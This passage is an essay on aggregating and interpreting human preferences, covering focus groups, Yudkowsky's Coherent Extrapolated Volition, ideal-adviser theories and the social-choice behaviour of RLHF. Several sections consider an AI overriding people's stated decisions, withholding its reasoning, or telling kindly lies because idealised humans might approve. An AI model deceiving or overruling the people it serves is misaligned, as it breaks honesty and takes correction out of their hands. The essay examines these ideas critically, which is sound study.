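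The model also has implications for how researchers choose a group's members. They often put similar people together, such as men with men or older people with older people, so that nobody dominates. If this produces groups of only supporters or only opponents, nobody changes anybody's mind, and the combined result matches the survey's. Deis finds that mixed groups of randomly chosen people give a better forecast when opponents hold their views much more firmly than supporters do.

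This result depends entirely on the assumption that one side is firmer than the other. If both sides are equally firm, the average stays where it was. New Coke fits the assumption, but it is a single case that Schindler picked after the fact. To know whether contagion in focus groups predicts contagion outside, we would also have to look at products that upset a focus group and then sold well, which rarely become famous case studies. The focus groups also met without the newspaper coverage and the rival company's full-page advertisements that people outside saw.

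Some drinkers who turned against New Coke had learned one relevant fact, that the old drink was gone, so their later opinion was better informed in that respect. Others seem to have turned against it because it was embarrassing not to. A company trying to avoid a boycott has to predict both kinds of change, but someone trying to find out what people would endorse on reflection has to tell them apart, and seeing hostility spread through a group isn't enough to do that.

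### A discussion or a small poll

Suppose that 12% of the public would be furious about a change, and a researcher picks eight people at random for a focus group. About 36% of such groups (0.88 to the eighth power) would include no one who is furious. A group with one furious member would show 12.5% opposition, but that person may win over others. A random sample of 2,000 would usually come within 1.5 percentage points of the true figure. Confident talkers make the group's count less accurate, and Deis cites research suggesting that men and older members tend to sway the others. A moderator who reports that "six out of eight liked it" has therefore run a small poll with a biased sample, and has let respondents hear each other's answers before giving their own.

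A focus group can supply the reason behind a preference. Someone who says that Coca-Cola shouldn't tamper with the drink she grew up with is objecting to any replacement, however good it tastes. A listener can infer that a better recipe won't satisfy her and that keeping the old one on sale probably will. Blind tastings would not lead to that conclusion, however many were run. The conclusion also doesn't depend on how many people in the room agreed with her, because one person is enough to show that the reason exists. This is interpretation in the sense used here, and it is close to what Merton meant by a hypothesis. Finding out how many people share the reason requires a proper sample afterwards.

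The reasons people give can also mislead. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. People in a focus group may also be sincerely mistaken about why they like something, and a moderator paid by the sponsor may hear the explanation the sponsor hopes for. The sponsor also decides what to ask, as it did with Product X. Coca-Cola did interpret what its focus groups said, but it put their anger down to peer pressure and discounted it.

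The company could have tested that interpretation by asking a large sample of people, in plain words, whether they would still buy Coke if the old recipe disappeared. That would have dealt with the ambiguity of Product X, but people would still have answered alone, before hearing what their neighbours thought. Withdrawing the old drink in one city for a few months would also have shown how people reacted after hearing from each other, but the company would have had to give up its secrecy.

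## Fred's two boxes and coherent extrapolated volition

Coca-Cola's reading of its focus groups was a guess about people's underlying wants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed interpretation on a far larger scale. An AI much more intelligent than any human would work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, and act on that. Yudkowsky was asking which goal would be worth giving an AI. He set aside how to build an AI that reliably pursues any goal at all, which he considered the harder problem.

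Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His stated preference is for A, while his informed preference, which Yudkowsky calls his volition, is for B. A helper who knows where the diamond is could advise Fred to ask for B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him learn from his mistake. Yudkowsky won't accept the reply that there is no problem because Fred chose box A and got it.

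Yudkowsky describes the problem with Fred's choice of box A in four ways: Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, he will later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he would have chosen B if he had known the facts. These all agree in Fred's case, but they can differ in others. For example, someone who grows fond of whatever she gets may never regret a choice that she wouldn't have made with better information.

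Fred's volition is harder to find when the question is bigger. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer and asks what code he would want for a superintelligent AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and versions of him whose lives had gone slightly differently would write different programs. But some of his current wishes already apply. For example, he wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

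### The clauses of the definition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would wish if they met certain conditions. One is knowing more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes. Another is thinking faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

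Coherent extrapolated volition also depends on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This goes beyond informed preference, because the AI corrects Fred's feelings as well as his factual beliefs. It has to decide which of his conflicting wishes represents him, and it bases that decision on the kind of person he hopes to be.

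Another condition is that people "had grown up farther together". The AI has to model people who talk to and influence one another, since nobody makes decisions in isolation from others. Robert Schindler wanted Coca-Cola to predict all of these influences, whereas Yudkowsky would let the AI ignore those that people would not want to count, such as trashy television.

The rest of the definition concerns what the AI does with the results. The extrapolation diverges where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, and there the AI should leave their options open. It should act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Two final clauses apply the method to itself. Before asking what Fred wants, the AI asks which of his desires he would want it to take into account. If people would prefer a different procedure, the AI can rewrite or replace its original one. Yudkowsky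 therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants rather than a blueprint for the future.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three quantities that should make the AI more cautious about an extrapolation. He calls them ad hoc, and he expected to replace them with something better.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
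| Spread | How unpredictable the volition is | You have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the volition contradicts itself | If you got a banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't you would complain |
| Distance | How hard the volition would be to explain to your present self | Fred would take a lot of persuading before he saw why his hatred of Steve shouldn't count |

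Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as somebody told him where the diamond was. At a medium distance, people would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would fail to understand the volition, rather than find it outrageous or annoying.

Improving people can lower or raise the spread. You may be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you might predictably move to Australia. But if you can't decide what kind of person to become, that uncertainty may carry over into millions of later choices.

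Distance matters more for some actions than for others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this would justify pushing cheesecake on people now, but he thinks it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

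### Adding up six billion volitions

Even a perfect account of what Fred would want doesn't tell the AI what to do for everybody. Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 was a measure he called coherence, which rises as more people actively agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. He says a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so the measure is not a simple majority vote.

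He gives no formula, but an invented one shows how this could happen. Each side's score is the number of people multiplied by the strength of their wish and by its clarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixty people whose wish has a strength of 1 and a clarity of 0.5 score 30. Ten people whose wish has a strength of 4 and a clarity of 1 score 40, and win. The twelve devoted drinkers of old Coke had the same kind of advantage in the earlier sum.

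Yudkowsky also made it easier to block an outcome than to pursue one. Steering humanity towards a particular future would take wide agreement, but ruling out a particular disaster would take much less, and the warning could come from more distant future selves.

He distrusted direct votes because people's decisions often conflict with their volitions, as Fred's does. A person's present decision would still carry some weight, but CEV could override it if it predicted that she would later be horrified by her choice. He thought that as people became wiser and better informed, the gap between their decisions and their volitions would close, and CEV would turn into direct voting without needing a special rule.

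By the time he published the essay, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about part of this. He thought a starting procedure that required broad compromise would be very hard to replace, because replacing it would also require broad compromise. The programmers' first attempt might then last for ever. He kept the rules in the text but moved them to a list of features that a good future society might have, and suggested that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely.

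The retraction changes which aggregation rule the AI starts with, but the AI still needs one. Somebody has to define what counts as a strong enough win. Yudkowsky also expects the majority of extrapolated volitions to settle questions such as whether chimpanzees should become citizens. Harsanyi had this two-step form in mind when he suggested correcting preferences before adding them. If the rule weighs strong wishes against weak ones, it has to compare different people's feelings, which Arrow thought was meaningless.

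The rule also has to specify who counts. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives equal weight to everyone now alive, including young children and tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, on the grounds that living people can choose to protect or include them if that is right. Yudkowsky also intends "everyone alive" as a natural point on which rival groups could agree. A commenter on the page disputes this, arguing that a rich person might want weight to follow present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might want future generations to count. Equal weights would also sharply reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they are unlikely to win those people's cooperation.

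Extrapolation could make the adding easier if it removed disagreements that rest on mistakes. But Adler (2016) points out in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that ideal-advisor theories of morality also face an aggregation problem. These theories identify moral facts with what a community of idealised advisors would prefer, and the advisors may still rank things differently. Arrow's theorem applies to their rankings just as it does to those of unreflective people.

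### Philosophers' ideal advisers

Philosophers had been working on the first step, finding out what is good for one person, for more than a century. In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 trace the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and Harsanyi to Peter Railton. In its simplest form, the idea is that something is good for you if you would want it with full information. That explains why you shouldn't drink a glass of bleach you have mistaken for water. But it wrongly implies that a woman who wants to see a film gains nothing by looking up when it starts, because her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look.

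Railton's 1986 version treats the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The woman's informed self doesn't need the film times but can see that she needs them.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe four of his objections. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. The second and third objections assume that an adviser must live some lives to judge them, and that living one life can spoil the experience of another. Sobel imagines an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He objects that remembering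 a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. Fourth, an adviser who has known perfection might decide that the ordinary person is so limited that she would be better off dead.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply by proposing a parliament made up of versions of one person. The AI simulates many versions of her, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade. This way, nobody has to choose one version to speak for her in advance, and no version needs amnesia. But no member of the parliament has lived every life, and if most of her possible lives would drive her insane, members picked at random might produce "a vote by the mad". Interpreting a single person also then involves aggregation, since the AI needs a voting rule to find out what she wants.

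It is a weaker answer to the objection about being better off dead. One commenter on Arbital suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the real person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such an adviser would see her as misinformed rather than hopeless, and could tell her how to improve her life.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. She argues that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about. A man who lacks empathy may be unmoved by an adviser who feels how much his blunt remarks hurt his friends. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves it would enjoy the pie. Rosati also doubts that the idea of an ideal adviser makes sense. To appreciate fully both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one,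 the adviser would have to be so adaptable that no settled personality remained to prefer one to the other.

Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to full information, so she might accept an adviser who knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati also claims that these accounts tie a person to her current motivations and leave no room to ask what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motivations include her ideals.

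Yudkowsky's definition similarly refers to the people we wish we were. His measure of distance also partly answers Rosati, because an adviser whom the person couldn't understand would have little power to direct her life, though the adviser could still warn her. The philosophers were trying to define what is good for a person, so a single counterexample is enough to refute their definitions. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that Yudkowsky wanted a way to find out what is good for a person, which can tolerate some error.

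In a comment on their post, Yudkowsky adds that an AI needs a question whose answer it can compute, or at least approximate. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" doesn't help until someone defines a win. He grants that people's decisions are messy and that turning an accurate model of them into coherent advice is not simple.

### If people still disagree

Extrapolated people may want different things, and Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent at all. He would let the programmers vary how far the AI extrapolates and try two orders of applying the steps, but if that fails, they should give up. According to a remark on LessWrong's page about the proposal, "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the parts of people's volitions that agree, not that the volitions must agree overall. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody would object to an AI turning them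 into paperclips, but their favourite pizza toppings would differ. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

One reason Yudkowsky gives to expect agreement is that many disputes rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But hatreds cancel out only when they are mutual. If most people dislike the same small minority, their wishes add up too.

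Leaving disputed matters alone isn't neutral either. If people remain divided over whether to keep chimpanzees in cages, an AI that does nothing leaves the chimpanzees in their cages. Arbital's answer is that a small group who care strongly about animals should be able to outweigh a majority who don't care much either way. That may well be right, but then the problem is again how to add up preferences rather than how to interpret them.

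### A cruel majority and the Last Judge

Reflection might not make people kind. Yudkowsky imagines a world where only 20% of people care about fairness. The other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. The rule would not harm the voters themselves. They might also vote to deny the 20% any further say. He calls this "a real possibility" but still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. If he wrote down ten rights, he says, he would get at least three wrong, and imposing them would amount to taking over the world.

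His safeguard is a possible Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also refuse to go ahead, but they could not adjust the result to their taste. If the first attempt failed, he would allow them perhaps three tries in total. Choosing one of three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

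The judge's horror would be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Some would be appalled that federal law had abolished slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. A good future would probably horrify us in some respects too, so a judge who rejects whatever looks horrifying might reject moral progress, but the check is useless if the judge approves everything.

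Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the AI first extrapolates everyone's volition, and then the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors vote on whether to accept the result. If they refuse, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If they refuse again, it shuts down. This protects against some disasters, but it gives a veto to a small group whose votes depend on how much each member contributed.

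Giving minorities more bargaining power creates a different danger. Yudkowsky had adopted a parliamentary model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates trade votes and can spend their limited influence on what matters most to them. If they fail to agree, one delegate chosen by lot decides everything. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* points out that this arrangement rewards people who want to hurt others.

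Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and the other 99% agree on a heaven. Hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If talks fail, the expected value for the 99% is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off with a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand all resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky conceded the point in a 2023 note on Arbital. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

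### The programmers' choice and what a group wants

The programmers also have power before any judge or parliament gets involved, because they write the starting procedure. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He defends it by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Neither side would accept the other's values, but each might advise the other to distrust its present opinions and extrapolate the whole of humanity. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree to let an experiment decide.

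Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that a group has nothing like the electron that physicists can measure. Fred exists before anyone extrapolates his volition, and he can open a box and complain. Humanity can't complain as a group until somebody has chosen a rule for settling disagreements, including disagreements about the rule itself. Many rules are reasonable, and each produces a "group" that wants something different, as with Conitzer and colleagues' twenty-three voters. A random-dictator rule can put a few hateful people in charge, and without that random choice, any united majority, however narrow, can do what it likes to everyone else.

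Cederborg also argues that what is good for a group need not be good for its members. For example, Gregg might want to upload his mind to a computer and let his cells die. The death of his cells would not show that somebody had misunderstood what Gregg wants, because a person and his cells are different kinds of thing. In the same way, an AI could carry out a group's wishes correctly and still do terrible things to individuals.

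Cederborg's test case is Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes doing so. Everyone else wants the AI to alter Dave's mind so that he stops liking it. They all feel equally strongly, nobody has views about autonomy, and everyone agrees that the group wants Dave changed. An AI that does what the group wants must change him, so it can't also give each person real influence over the wishes it adopts about them, which would require leaving Dave alone. Cederborg thinks each person needs that influence to be safe from a powerful AI.

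The case shows that the two aims can conflict, but not how often they would. Real people do have views about autonomy, and those views might protect Dave. Yudkowsky considered letting each person's volition govern that person's own life, but rejected this as a starting point. He argued that a collective procedure can later hand control to individuals, whereas separate individuals would have no way to revise the rules between them, so any mistake would be permanent. He also worried that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to grow into a human adult, so an AI that extrapolated from the baby alone might turn it into something else. He acknowledged that his choice is wrong if libertarians are right about coercion.

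Yudkowsky's case for starting collectively is strongest if the procedure will correct its own mistakes. But he allows that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He says he doesn't mind as long as the result is a good place to live. That leaves the question of who decides whether it is good, which might matter to Dave because he would have to live there.

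### When Fred still says no

Paternalism means overriding what people say they want for their own good. Yudkowsky warns against paternalism between humans in section 2.2 of the essay. He argues that nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. The same rule would protect Rousseau's citizen who is "forced to be free".

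Yudkowsky then makes an exception for machines. Suppose Fred owns a genie that can grant any wish, and he makes one that will kill him. The genie tries to explain the danger, but Fred tells it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred. People's wishes become more dangerous when something very powerful carries them out, so he thinks humans and genies need different precautions.

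The example gives the genie a good reason to refuse Fred's request, but much less reason to do something else that he has not asked for. Yudkowsky's preference for vetoes reflects this difference, as does his suggestion that CEV might provide a few understandable background rules and leave people to run their own lives. But the exception also depends on the machine being a much better judge than Fred's friends. Yudkowsky wants proof of that before anyone turns it on, and says he would trust a design only as far as he had seen it work.

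The helper can often avoid the problem by showing people the facts. If somebody opens both boxes, Fred will ask for B himself, and his stated preference will match his volition. This works for most short-distance cases in which there is time, but not when Fred would need years of education to understand, and CEV was designed for those cases. Yudkowsky thinks that arguing with your own extrapolated volition would be silly and harmful, and that a CEV should not display its reasoning to people. He also insists that it has no moral authority and that he would feel no duty to change his opinions to match it. This is less reassuring than showing people the facts, because they could keep their own opinions but would have no explanation to challenge.

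### Aspirations and a minimum standard

Kazeev and Phan (2026) try to hold AI to people's better wishes without predicting their final ones. Their paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, rejects aggregated preferences as a goal for AI. They argue that people want accuracy and honesty when they think about it, but in the moment reward whatever agrees with them. Even settled local values can keep a society in a bad state. In a European survey they cite, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An AI that helped people adapt to this would help preserve it.

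In place of such preferences, they propose a minimum standard, or "floor". The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful while doing so. By lawful they mean applying rules predictably and impartially, not obeying every statute. If it meets this standard, the AI can adapt to different cultures and present a range of reasonable views on matters such as how to weigh growth against conservation.

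Kazeev and Phan share Yudkowsky's distrust of revealed preference but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". CEV still makes what humanity would want the test of what is right, so the programmers have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation before they can use the answer. Accuracy and competence are already part of what Yudkowsky means by knowing more and thinking faster, and people can test an AI for both today. The two proposals differ most on honesty. If idealised humans approved of some kindly deception, an AI that followed CEV would deceive people, whereas the floor would still require it to be honest.

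Quietly moving the diamond into box A would give Fred what he wants, but it seems to break the honesty rule because it leaves him believing that he guessed correctly. Handing him box B with an explanation would follow the rule. Kazeev and Phan regard flattery and paternalistic lies as forms of the same fault, because both deceive people, whether to win approval or to improve results. They would let an AI choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but not invent anything. The rule limits how an AI may overrule people but doesn't settle when it should.

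They also consider the objection that their floor is a bundle of Western values. They accept that it comes from a tradition, but say that each part can be tested by something other than popularity: accuracy by facts, competence by outcomes, honesty by the AI's own beliefs, and lawfulness by predictable application. This answer is reasonable for factual questions but weaker for some of the values they most want to exclude.

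Kazeev and Phan use corporal punishment as one example. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Physical punishment in the home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so an AI could give a parent there accurate, honest instructions for something legal. Kazeev and Phan can point to evidence that it harms children's development, but by their own account the user's goal determines which outcomes count, and the parent's goal may be obedience. The judgment that the child's welfare matters more has to come from outside the floor.

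## Training a language model on pooled comparisons

Companies already train language models on what large numbers of people prefer, though nobody knows how to compute humanity's extrapolated volition. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to write the kind they pick. Conitzer and colleagues described it in 2024 as the main way that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their models more capable and easier to control. RLHF adds up people's choices without interpreting what each person meant by them.

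### From pairs of answers to one score

A model that has only learned to predict text from the internet may write repetitive or harmful answers. RLHF changes its behaviour in three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The company repeats this with many prompts and many raters.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number, so that the answers raters tended to pick get higher numbers.
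3. It trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

The second step needs a formula that connects choices with numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

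1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.05 if that probability was 95% and 3 if it was 5%, so confident mistakes add large penalties.

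The formula includes the answers but not the rater. It assumes that every answer has one true value, which all the raters perceive with some random error. That is reasonable for a sum in arithmetic, but less so for how blunt a reply should be, because two raters can disagree about that without either making an error. If six raters out of ten pick A, the fit is the same whether all ten lean slightly towards A or six firmly support it and four firmly oppose it.

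The third step can magnify small differences. In an idealised version, training multiplies an answer's old probability by e^(s × reward), where s measures how strongly the company trains the model towards high reward. If two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.3, the better-scoring answer becomes 1.35 times as likely as the other when s is 1, and about 400 times as likely when s is 20. A popular variant called direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula and assumption.

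### The fit is a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when raters' choices depend on hidden context, meaning something the reward model has no information about, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater had. They proved that the fitted rewards then rank answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another answer picked at random, which gives the same order as counting points on full ballots.

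To prove this, suppose we raise one answer's reward slightly. Its predicted win rate against every rival rises, which improves the fit if the answer had been winning more often than predicted and worsens it if less often. So at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. Since the predicted win rate always rises with the reward, the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

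The result holds under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons, rewards that can be set independently for each answer, and pairs in which both answers are drawn at random from the same pool. If some answers turn up more often than others, wins against them count for more. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the margin. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

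Borda count has the merit of favouring answers that most people find acceptable over those that divide them, although critics say this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that it ranks answers in the same order as average utility does if people's disagreements about each answer follow the same pattern. The two rankings can differ when a few people have much more at stake than the rest.

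Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 out of 100 customers each lose one unit of well-being when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 each gain ten. Mentioning it gives a net gain of 200 − 80 = 120 units. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

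### Five people and three colours

With three or more options, the fitted ranking can also contradict the majority's preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | red | green | blue |
| Three people | blue | red | green |

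Red gets two points from each of the two people who put it first and one from each of the other three, a total of 7. Blue gets two points from each of those three, a total of 6, and green gets 2. Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the same five people gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These are the win rates that the rewards predict:

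| | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer red to blue | 40% | 58% |
| Prefer red to green | 100% | 82% |
| Prefer blue to green | 60% | 78% |

No three rewards can match all three actual shares. The best fit matches each colour's average share (red's is 70% in both columns) but predicts the wrong winner between red and blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small Google language model, Gemma 2, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. After RLHF, the model named red almost every time. When they took green off the list and trained again, it named blue, even though nobody in the simulated population had changed their preference between red and blue.

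Adding an option can also make blue win. Suppose the list includes navy, which all five people rank just below blue. The three people who like blue now put two colours above red, and blue beats red by 11 points to 9. Something similar can easily happen with language models, because the answers that raters compare come from a model that may phrase one idea in ten ways and another in only one. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody must first decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

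The three people could also get blue by falsely claiming to prefer green to red. Blue would then score 6, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to do this. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, think the problem is less pressing than in an election, because there are so many possible answers and the result is a scoring rule rather than a single winner.

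Red isn't obviously the wrong result. Nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. If each step down the ranking reduces everyone's well-being by the same amount, red gives the larger total. If the three people love blue and hardly care about the other two shades, blue gives the larger total. But it is hard to defend a method whose choice between red and blue depends on how many shades happen to be on the list.

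### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the Borda count with a maximal lottery, a rule that gives each option a probability instead of picking a single winner. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly name a colour, and a random member of the population decides the winner by choosing the colour they prefer. A maximal lottery is a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. With the five people above, that means always naming blue, because a majority prefers blue to either other colour. If majorities go in a circle, every colour loses to another, so the safe plan is to name each colour a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

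A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model to play this game with its answers. In the experiments, a method of this type named blue almost every time, whether or not green was on the list. When preferences went in a circle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

The lottery has drawbacks. Someone who asks the same contested question twice may get opposite answers, though Conitzer and colleagues see a case for some randomness on controversial questions, since any single answer leaves out considerations from the other side. Near-copies of an answer can still affect the lottery, according to Halpern and colleagues, though exact copies don't. When there is a majority winner, the lottery also gives even a bare majority everything it wants, so the college chatbot would still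 never mention the Pell Grant.

### Equal votes and unequal stakes

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much well-being such methods can lose. They describe the fitted rewards as the preferences of a "mythical" user, who may resemble nobody in the population. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means people may get only half of what they could have had.

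In the model, each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. People choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own utilities, and β measures how reliably they pick the answer that is better for them. When β is 5, someone comparing an answer of utility 1 with an answer of utility 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable, as this version of their proof shows. Suppose 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everybody else values A at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. If β is 5, the small group almost always picks A, and the large group picks A's rival 52.5% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons overall. The other answers also split evenly against one another, so the pooled data look as if everyone were indifferent. But A is worth 0.048 to the average person, and each of the others only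 0.019. If there are many answers, any rule that works from these data can only guess which one is A, and will probably achieve about 40% of the utility that choosing A would give.

This argument assumes that each person makes one comparison. If each person made two or more, a well-designed rule might be able to use the fact that the same people choose A each time. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that never favours an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Most respected rules meet this condition.

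Their main results, for large β, are roughly as follows:

| | Worst-case distortion, model free to change | Worst-case distortion, model kept close to its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | at least β, at most a multiple of β² | can grow exponentially with β |

Reliable choosers make the problem worse because a person who always picks the better answer gives the same response whether it is slightly or vastly better. Their choices therefore give no information about how much is at stake, whereas hesitation would have given some.

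The exponential result holds only in special cases, where raters mostly compare answers that the finished model will hardly ever give. Fitting those comparisons makes the reward model less accurate on the rarer ones, and the language model then has to choose among the answers that the reward model scored inaccurately. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can get when raters compare the same answers that the finished model gives. All these figures are worst cases, not estimates of how much a typical chatbot loses.

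### Scoring answers nobody has compared

Voting theory usually deals with a fixed list of candidates. A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes rewards from features of the text and can't set each answer's reward independently. Halpern and colleagues recount a 2024 proof about reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. The best fit can score answer B above answer A even if every rater prefers A, which no standard voting rule does. This can happen because the same weights apply to every comparison, so the fit may get a unanimous pair wrong to do better on the others.

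Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that more detailed features can also make a reward model's fit worse. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two thirds of comparisons. To predict this, the model must give each answer a reward 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than the one it beats. A's reward would then have to be 2.08 higher than itself, which is impossible. A cruder model that cannot distinguish two of the answers avoids part of this contradiction, but it has to predict an even split between them, which is also wrong.

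The total error therefore comes from treating different answers as the same and from circular preferences, which no single score can fit. More detail reduces the first source of error but tends to expose more circular preferences. In tests on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This is useful for fitting a reward model, but treating two answers as the same doesn't resolve people's disagreements about them.

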